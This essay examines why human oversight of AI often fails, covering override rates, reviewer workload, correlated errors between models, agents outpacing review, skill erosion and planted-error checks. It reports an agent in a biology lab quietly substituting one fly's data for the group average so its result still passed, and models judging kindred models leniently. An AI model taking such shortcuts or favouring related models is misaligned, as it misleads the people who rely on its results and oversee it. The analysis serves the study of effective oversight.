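All three offices report an override rate of 0.9%. The first needs few more overrides. In the second, reviewers see most of the errors but keep quiet, so the remedy is to change the targets or the workload. The third needs reviewers who check more carefully, and relaxing its targets alone would achieve little. A high override rate is also inconclusive. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, hiring and lending professionals often overrode the AI without making better choices.

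A target for matching the algorithm's predictions makes the rate even less informative. If case managers arrange for patients to leave on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate in the records. If the company then adds those stays to its database, it will base later predictions partly on them.

To tell whether the AI is accurate or one of the other two explanations is true, the deployer needs to know how many accepted outputs were wrong. Independent professionals could re-examine a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Appeals are a poor substitute because patients decide whether to file them, so the appealed cases are not a random sample. For the offices in the table, a sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain about 18 errors at the second or third office and probably none at the first.

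To tell pressure from inattention, a deployer needs evidence of what reviewers thought before they decided. It could ask some of them to record a confidential opinion on each case that has no effect on their performance evaluation, and compare it with the decision they signed. If they call an output wrong in private and then accept it, they noticed the error and chose not to object. Computer logs can also show that a reviewer never opened the patient's file and so noticed nothing in it, but not whether the reviewer was indifferent or had too many cases to read it.

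Changes in an employer's rules may offer the best evidence that targets discourage disagreement, because they alter the pressure while much else stays the same. NaviHealth tightened its target between 2022 and 2023. If case managers' requests for extensions fell sharply at that point, while the patients were similar and the algorithm was the same, better predictions could not explain the drop. The count would have to include requests that managers considered but never sent, which official override statistics leave out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation and pay records that could help show whether such a drop occurred. Much of that material may become public only if the case goes to trial.

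## Why some sectors cannot easily reject or withdraw AI output

A reviewer may notice an error and be willing to object, with no penalty for doing so, but still let the output stand because nobody can do the work another way. In the model *d × w × a*, *a* is the chance that a workable alternative exists, and in this case it is low. A law or job description can give a reviewer the authority to reject an output, but it doesn't provide another way to do the work.

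Whether it makes sense to reject an AI depends on what would replace it. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly scans show something urgent, and a faulty update causes its AI tool to miss 25 of them. If the hospital switches the tool off and its radiologists can read 700 scans in time, about 15 urgent scans go unread, so switching off is better. If they can read only 400, about 30 go unread, and keeping the faulty tool does less harm. The example assumes that radiologists miss nothing in the scans they read and that a late reading is as bad as a missed one. The fewer radiologists a hospital has, the worse its AI can become before switching it off is safer.

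### More outputs than anyone can check

A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day can spend 9.6 minutes on each case if there are 50 cases, but only about 58 seconds if there are 500. Reviewing all 500 at 9.6 minutes each would take ten reviewers. If the employer hires nobody else and the reviewer still spends 9.6 minutes on each case, 450 cases a day go through unread.

Redoing the work takes even longer. If 5% of the 500 outputs are wrong and each takes an hour to redo by hand, correcting them takes 25 hours a day. A reviewer who already knew which 25 were wrong, and so spent no time checking, could redo only 8 of them, so *a* would be 0.32.

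Software companies already face this problem. A colleague normally reviews each change a developer makes to a program before it takes effect. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code in each change that a person submitted rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer now produces about three times as much code (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1), and reviewers working the same hours have about a third of the time for each line. AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting.

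Other companies report similar strain. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a bottleneck. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research programme on software delivery, describes a "verification tax", in which developers save time writing code but then use that time to audit it.

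Adding an AI reviewer may not help human reviewers keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Reviewers had more to do because changes were larger and more frequent, and because some developers took too little responsibility for code that AI had written for them. Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up. This is only a correlation, and the teams under the most pressure may have been the ones that turned to AI review. Developers found AI review more useful when their employer gave them time for reviews and when colleagues checked their own changes more thoroughly before submitting them.

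Rejecting a change is less harmful in software than in medicine or public benefits, because the old version of the program usually keeps running and the rejection only causes a delay. The exception is an urgent repair, such as a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using.

### Staffing plans that assume the AI works

An organisation that expects AI to save labour can leave posts empty or spend the money elsewhere. If a breast screening programme cut its staff in line with the 44% saving in the MASAI trial and then had to withdraw the AI, it could read only 56% of its mammograms in the old way.

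British radiology shows how hard it would be to rebuild that capacity. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department replied, found the country short of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32% of those it needs. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, complex scans have increased by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%. Even so, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. In England, nearly a million scan results took more than a month to reach patients' doctors in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

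But these departments do not yet depend on AI. Three-quarters of them use it. Among those that use it to interpret images, 73% said it had not changed their workload, 13% said it had reduced it and 15% said it had increased it. One radiologist told the College that AI slowed down urgent stroke reports, because radiologists checking it often found that it was wrong and then had to explain why. Most of these departments could probably switch off their image-reading tools without losing capacity. The survey covered a single year, and some tools may have been too new to save any time.

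The departments do depend on outside help. Their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours, and private companies report 28%. Of the departments' directors, 86% had concerns about the quality of outsourced reports and 90% about the extra work they create, such as double-checking. Total spending on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff nevertheless rose by 11% in 2025, to £362 million. That would pay for about 3,000 consultants, more than the whole shortfall, but there aren't yet enough consultants to hire. In Northern Ireland, specialist training takes six years on average. If hospitals come to rely on AI in the same way, doubts about its quality may have just as little effect on how much they use it.

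Public benefits offices can get into the same position faster, because claims arrive every week and people need the money to live on. In a hypothetical office, 1,000 claims arrive each week. With AI, the staff can decide 1,100, and without it they can decide 400. If the office suspends the AI for four weeks, it builds up a backlog of 2,400 claims. When the AI returns, the office has room for only 100 extra claims a week, so it needs another 24 weeks to catch up. In general, the time needed to recover is

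**L × (D − M)/(C − D)**

where *L* is the length of the interruption, *D* the number of claims that arrive each week, *M* the number staff can decide without AI and *C* the number they can decide with it. An office that has cut its spare capacity to save money makes *C − D* small, so even a short suspension leads to months of late payments. Managers who can do this sum will hesitate to suspend a system that is making mistakes, even where the EU AI Act will require it.

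### Systems that feed other systems

A bank's fraud detection system gives each card payment a risk score, and other systems use it within seconds to approve the payment, refuse it, freeze the account or alert the customer. Staff can easily override the score for one customer who phones to complain, but they cannot easily reject all of the scores, because they would then have to judge every payment themselves. If the bank handles a million payments a day and each takes two minutes to judge, one day's payments would take one person more than 4,000 working days.

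A bank that uses AI to score payments for fraud needs a rule for when the score is missing. If it handles a million payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, approving everything lets through 1,000 frauds a day, and refusing everything blocks 999,000 honest payments. A bank that has kept its older, simpler rules, such as a limit on unusual foreign purchases, can use those instead, though it will make more mistakes. Credit decisions are less urgent, because a loan applicant can usually wait a day for a person to review the file. But a lender that buys its scores from an agency, as in the SCHUFA case, may not have the data or staff to produce its own.

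An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, showed both kinds of failure. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's machine-learning system uses to tell people from bots. According to Cloudflare, the newer version of its traffic software crashed while loading the file, and many sites, including ChatGPT, returned errors for about three hours. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked visitors with low scores also blocked real people. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the new file from spreading and restored an earlier copy.

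Restoring an earlier copy works only if that copy was sound. Unlike with a withdrawal, everyone expects a system to come back after an outage. A business can't ask customers to wait, as it could during a three-hour outage, while it decides whether its AI has been making unfair decisions for a year. Organisations may also choose the default that is easiest for them, as Innovaccer did when it planned to approve every WISeR request until its software was ready.

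### Agents that act before anyone can review

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, produce a high volume of output and are linked to other systems. A radiologist can reject an AI finding before anyone acts on it, but by the time a person reviews an agent's work, the agent may already have edited files, sent messages and bought something because of an early mistake. Rejecting its latest step does not undo the earlier ones.

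In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. The supervisor is usually also the person who wants the task done, and must keep approving requests for the agent to continue. This leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a provider counts approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them, careless approvals may teach it to produce plans that are easy to skim.

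*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, illustrates how much text a human reviewer may have to read. Researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it, so a reviewer could read about 16 such logs in an eight-hour day, with no time left to check them.

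Reading only an agent's answer is quicker than going through its steps, but can miss a serious fault. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could analyse the movements of fruit flies when a light went on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average speed for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

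Passi and Singh say that people need to understand a system, see what it is doing and have control over it before they can intervene usefully. In the systems they studied, builders tended to concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, people may not be able to tell when to pause the agent. Passi and Singh want deployers to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access or order it to start again. This would settle who has the authority, but someone would still have to finish the job. If an agent stops with 80% of a task complete, that person has to work out whether the rest is routine or the agent went wrong much earlier.

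Agents are harder to supervise than search engines. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is still changing. People could still adapt, as they did to search engines, by learning to give agents fewer permissions or smaller tasks. But every such limit gives up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Passi and Singh note that an agent loses much of its practical value if users have to review every action.

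The law does little to settle this trade-off. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's supervision rules suit systems whose effects pass through a human user, but fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without one. Many agents may also fall outside the high-risk category, in which case Article 14 does not apply to them.

### A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

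A deployer that can't afford enough people might use another provider's AI as a fallback, or to check the first one's work. As with a radiologist and an AI, the second helps only where it does not fail on the same cases as the first. Suppose each of two AI checkers misses a share *m* of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

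**m² + ρm(1 − m)**

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they miss 13.6%. With a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, so the second checker adds nothing.

The main evidence that language models share errors comes from two papers published in 2025. The first, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

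Random guessing is a low baseline, because question writers often include one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and people might converge on it too. The cause matters less to a deployer than the result, because two models' agreement on a wrong answer looks like confirmation either way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that allows for accuracy:

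**(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)**

Two models count as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. By their measure, models' mistakes became more alike as they became more capable.

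In tests, models judging other models' answers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% from a rival model, although the rival answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly (51% against 41%).

Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get these problems right. The count is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case a deployer could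 still treat their disagreement as a warning.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors and estimated that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2.

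Software companies already rely heavily on AI to check code. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations use AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate statement of what the program should do can only compare the code with itself. For example, it may confirm that a discount calculation runs correctly even if the calculation allows discounts above the intended limit of 20%.

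AI review is still useful, because a model can evidently catch many of its own mistakes when someone asks it to look for a particular kind. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. The models flagged 70, or 79%. Every sample was faulty, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise on sound code.

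A different model may catch more errors than the model that wrote the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model combined with one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to exclude a batch of results whose origin was uncertain.

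Buying from two vendors gives a deployer some protection, but less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models were independent. Vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models, so the paper recommends measuring how often two systems fail together, and doing so again after every update.

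Shared errors can also leave people without alternatives, because a job applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's model is less likely to find another firm that judges differently. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

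### Dependence that organisations can and cannot reverse

Some dependence can be reversed with enough money and time, and some cannot be reversed at all. Most of the examples in this section are reversible, but not always as soon as people need. A country can train more radiologists over ten years, but that does not help a hospital that needs them tonight, and for its patients the dependence might as well be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper on catastrophic risks, makes a similar distinction, arguing that handing decisions to AI is not a permanent loss of control as long as people keep replacement options and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss of human expertise, which the next section covers, could remove some of those options.

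Several organisations have withdrawn automated systems, sometimes within days. In August 2020, the UK government abandoned the grades from Ofqual's algorithm in England four days after publishing A-level results. Students received their teachers' grades unless the algorithm's were higher. The teachers' grades were an imperfect replacement because they were more generous than examiners' grades in earlier years, but the government could switch to them quickly because schools had already submitted one for every student.

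Another reason Australia's Robodebt scheme was easier to stop is that it issued debt notices, so nobody went without a payment when the government ended it. A system that accuses people or demands money from them can often be stopped without a replacement, but one that decides whether they receive money or treatment usually can't.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to help answer them. In August, before the cuts took effect, the bank conceded that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, and let the employees keep them. It did not withdraw the bot, but it kept people who could take the calls the bot could not handle. Because these employees had not yet left, the bank did not have to recruit or train replacements.

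## How relying on AI erodes the skill needed to check it

Commonwealth Bank could keep its call-centre staff because they still knew how to do the work. An organisation can also lose that knowledge without losing any staff. Once an AI does a task, professionals practise it less and get worse at it. As a result, they catch fewer of the AI's errors, and the organisation comes to rely on the AI more, which gives them even less practice.

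Losing skill can lower two factors in the model *d × w × a* at once, because noticing an error (*d*) and doing the work without the AI (*a*) often require the same knowledge. If both factors fall by a quarter, reviewers stop about 44% fewer of the wrong outputs, since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before modern AI. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. An operator who has spent years watching may therefore be a beginner again. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving strangely.

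Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring the automated plants of the time had once run them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so a good record in the early years of automation is a poor guide to later ones. Suppose an office replaces 10% of its staff each year with people who have only ever worked with AI and cannot do the job without it. If original staff and new hires are equally likely to leave, only 48% of the office can work unaided after seven years (0.9^7), even if the original staff forget nothing. If only original staff leave, the share falls to zero after ten years.

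Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with people who have to act within seconds or minutes. A claims reviewer has time to look up a forgotten rule, but only if they realise there is one.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Evidence about experienced professionals is scarce. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI and found only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the study could compare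 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of about a fifth that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

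On days with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is more than they found without it in the same months, but no more than they found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of such tools, if doctors in those trials perform worse on days without AI than they used to.

The study could not establish that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may simply have been rushed or tired. The researchers had no data on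 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

The fall was also uneven. Detection among the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men it dropped by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which could happen if those centres had begun with an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these were too rare to draw a firm conclusion.

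Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor who is used to the tool marking polyps may search the screen less actively when it is off. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

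### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

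| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because when the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days.

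But the trial does not rule out a lasting loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained an average of 17 months' practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. And because the trial counted larger polyps, it could not show whether doctors began to miss small adenomas.

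Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years of using it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

The evidence that AI permanently damages experienced endoscopists' skills is therefore weak, and the evidence that they do worse on days without it depends mainly on the Polish study. But even a temporary loss matters to a hospital whose AI fails overnight, because its doctors, like those in Poland, will have been using the tool the day before and won't have had months to readjust.

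### An accounting firm that gave up its software

An organisation may not discover that its staff have lost skills until the software they relied on is gone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm installed a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The program calculated how much value each asset lost every year, tracked the differences between the accounting and tax figures, and produced finished tax reports. It followed programmed rules and was not a learning system.

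The program worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before submitting them. When the tax agency asked a question, one accountant copied the answer from the program. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. To keep the team's knowledge up to date, the firm sent one employee to outside training and shared the material in internal sessions. Another accountant recalled tuning out during those sessions because the software had already taken care of everything.

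In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general system that had no such functions. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. The accountants had failed to record differences that the old program handled automatically, and some hadn't known this step existed. The employee with the outside training had left soon after managers decided to drop the program, so the firm had to hire consultants from the program's developer to trace the errors. The accountants then relearned the work by doing it in spreadsheets.

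Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In one, an accountant who relies on the program pays less attention, loses skill and finds the task harder, which makes the program more attractive. In the other, the firm's results improve, so managers see no reason to spend money maintaining skills. Both loops can go unnoticed for as long as the program works, which in this case was seven years.

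The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. It also groups a senior accountant with 15 years at the firm, who had forgotten things, with two others who had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning by asking 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two pieces of code with a programming library they had never used. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The assistant group had finished the coding only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

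The gap between engineers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, suggests that engineers without AI learned this by running into more errors and fixing them. Engineers who had the AI write all their code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups had only four and seven members. The engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. The quiz also tested what people remembered minutes later, so it did not measure what they could do after a year in the job.

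*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached two elite competitions. This correlation may not be causal, since users may have turned to AI because they were losing interest.

AI can also change what juniors learn from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that in 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior staff how to write code because AI answered those questions. They still asked about a project's conventions and design. Senior staff may therefore have fewer chances to notice what a junior colleague does not understand.

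The evidence on law students is mixed. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School contrasts two randomised trials. In a Cornell University study, students who used AI on one task did worse and gave up sooner on later tasks without it. A University of Minnesota trial found no such harm. It compared about 100 law students who used AI either from the start of a project or only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that those who used AI early did better at later stages, even without it. Because all the stages belonged to one project, the students may have understood that material better without becoming better at legal reasoning in general.

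### Misjudging one's own competence

People can also be wrong about how much skill they have left. The accounting firm's team leader said that nobody recognised the danger while the program was in use. Good results hide a loss of skill when the AI produces them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, so a teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that they were learning more.

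*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a similar result from a study lasting several weeks. Participants did better with AI assistance, but over the weeks they became less accurate on new items immediately after using it.

These studies show how a person could be misled, but they did not compare people's ratings of their own ability with test results. There is therefore weaker evidence that people overestimate themselves than that AI can slow learning. Some people instead doubt their ability. One developer in *Verification-Conditioned Use* expected never to become as good at programming as someone who grew up without AI. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, doctors lost confidence in their own judgement although it had not got worse.

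If reviewers and managers overestimate the reviewers' skill, they will trust a check that no longer catches many errors. Reviewers who underestimate their own skill may notice an error but assume the AI is right, which lowers *w*, the willingness to object.

### Which skills can an organisation afford to lose?

Losing some skills is a normal result of progress. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who no longer need to change gear by hand, and point out that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning useful ones. Anthropic similarly expects remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less than designing a system well.

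AI can also teach. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied a new topic with AI scored higher on an unaided test, and still did a week later.

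Professional trainees have benefited from AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with an AI tool later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance still outperformed others when they worked without it.

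Fan concludes that AI's effect on unaided ability ranges from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, and seems to depend on how much of the thinking the learner does. Fan also finds that no existing study can show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

A skill is not obsolete if a reviewer needs it to recognise a wrong output, or if someone would need it to keep the work going without the AI. An engineer can look up a forgotten command, but has to be able to tell why a program is faulty in order to review it. The skill that the accounting firm's staff lost had seemed obsolete only because the program was still available and still correct. Without that skill, they could no longer check the tax reports for which they were legally responsible.

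The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this argument to the reviewers on whom the EU's AI Act and GDPR rely. It raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writing none, would stop noticing that an important clause is missing. It claims that many reviewers could no longer do the job unaided, but offers no data. Reviewing is also practice, so a lawyer who reads every draft closely may stay good at spotting omissions. But approving drafts unread becomes more tempting as the AI improves, and lawyers who do this practise neither writing nor checking.

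Laws that reserve decisions for qualified professionals, such as California's law on insurance denials, do not detect this decline. A licence shows that a physician once learned to judge whether care is necessary, but not that the physician can still do so after five years of signing an AI's recommendations.

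## Measures that could make supervision effective or replace it

An employer can add known errors to the material a reviewer checks to test whether the reviewer still catches errors. Paying the reviewer for each one corrected also gives them a reason to look. This helps with inattention, but reviewers who are afraid to object, or who have no other way to get the work done, need different measures.

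### Planting errors in the work

Yin and colleagues designed their planted-error check for reviewers whose effort falls as the AI improves. The employer replaces a random share *ρ* of the AI's outputs with wrong ones whose correct answers it already knows, and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. Since the reviewer can't tell which outputs are planted, the bonus rewards checking all of them. In the simple case, where a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a share *e* of the errors at a cost of *e²/2*, the expected payoff per output is

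**ρbe − e²/2**

Setting the gain from a little more effort equal to its cost, as in the earlier model, gives

**e = ρb**

This result does not depend on the AI's error rate. With *ρ* = 0.05 and *b* = 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong once in ten outputs or once in a million.

Over 1,000 outputs, this reviewer corrects 25 of the 50 planted errors and earns 250. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of the other 950, the reviewer also corrects about 0.5 real errors, so the employer pays roughly 530 per real error caught. Getting the same effort by paying for correct outputs would cost 999,500 per real error. Even with the check, supervision isn't always worthwhile, because the cost per real error caught would be ten times as high if the AI's error rate fell to 0.01%.

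The employer also pays for the time reviewers spend on test outputs, which is 24 minutes of an eight-hour day at *ρ* = 0.05, and somebody has to prepare those outputs. Planting 1% of outputs and paying a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort in the simple case and waste less time, but a large, rare bonus appeals less to people who dislike risk.

Paying reviewers a bonus only for corrections can also encourage needless overrides. If reviewers just have to decide whether a scan shows a bleed, one who reversed every output would collect every bonus, an average of 0.5 per output, without looking at any scans. Deducting 1 for each correct output reversed would turn that gain into an average loss of 0.45. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one.

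The paper tested the check only in simulations, where it reduced the budget needed for two statistical estimates by about 70% and 80%. The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses as the model predicts, except in one test, where they responded about half as strongly on average. The simulations don't show how real reviewers would respond.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have used a similar check for more than two decades. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This mainly gives screeners feedback and practice, not a bonus for each detection.

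Laboratory experiments suggest that practice with frequent errors might help supervisors catch rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007), found that short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

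The follow-up attributed most misses to people becoming less willing to report a target rather than less able to see one. Planting threats may therefore increase false alarms as well as detections. These experiments measured how volunteers respond to rare targets and do not show how many more real weapons airports find by planting threats. That is hard to measure because airports seldom learn about the weapons they miss.

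### Planted errors that reviewers recognise or let through

A reviewer who can recognise planted errors can earn the bonus without checking anything else. In Yin and colleagues' model, effort on ordinary outputs depends on how likely the reviewer thinks each one is to be planted. If reviewers suspect ordinary outputs only 80% as often as *ρ* implies, this effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can spot every planted error at a glance, it falls to zero, while their test results look perfect.

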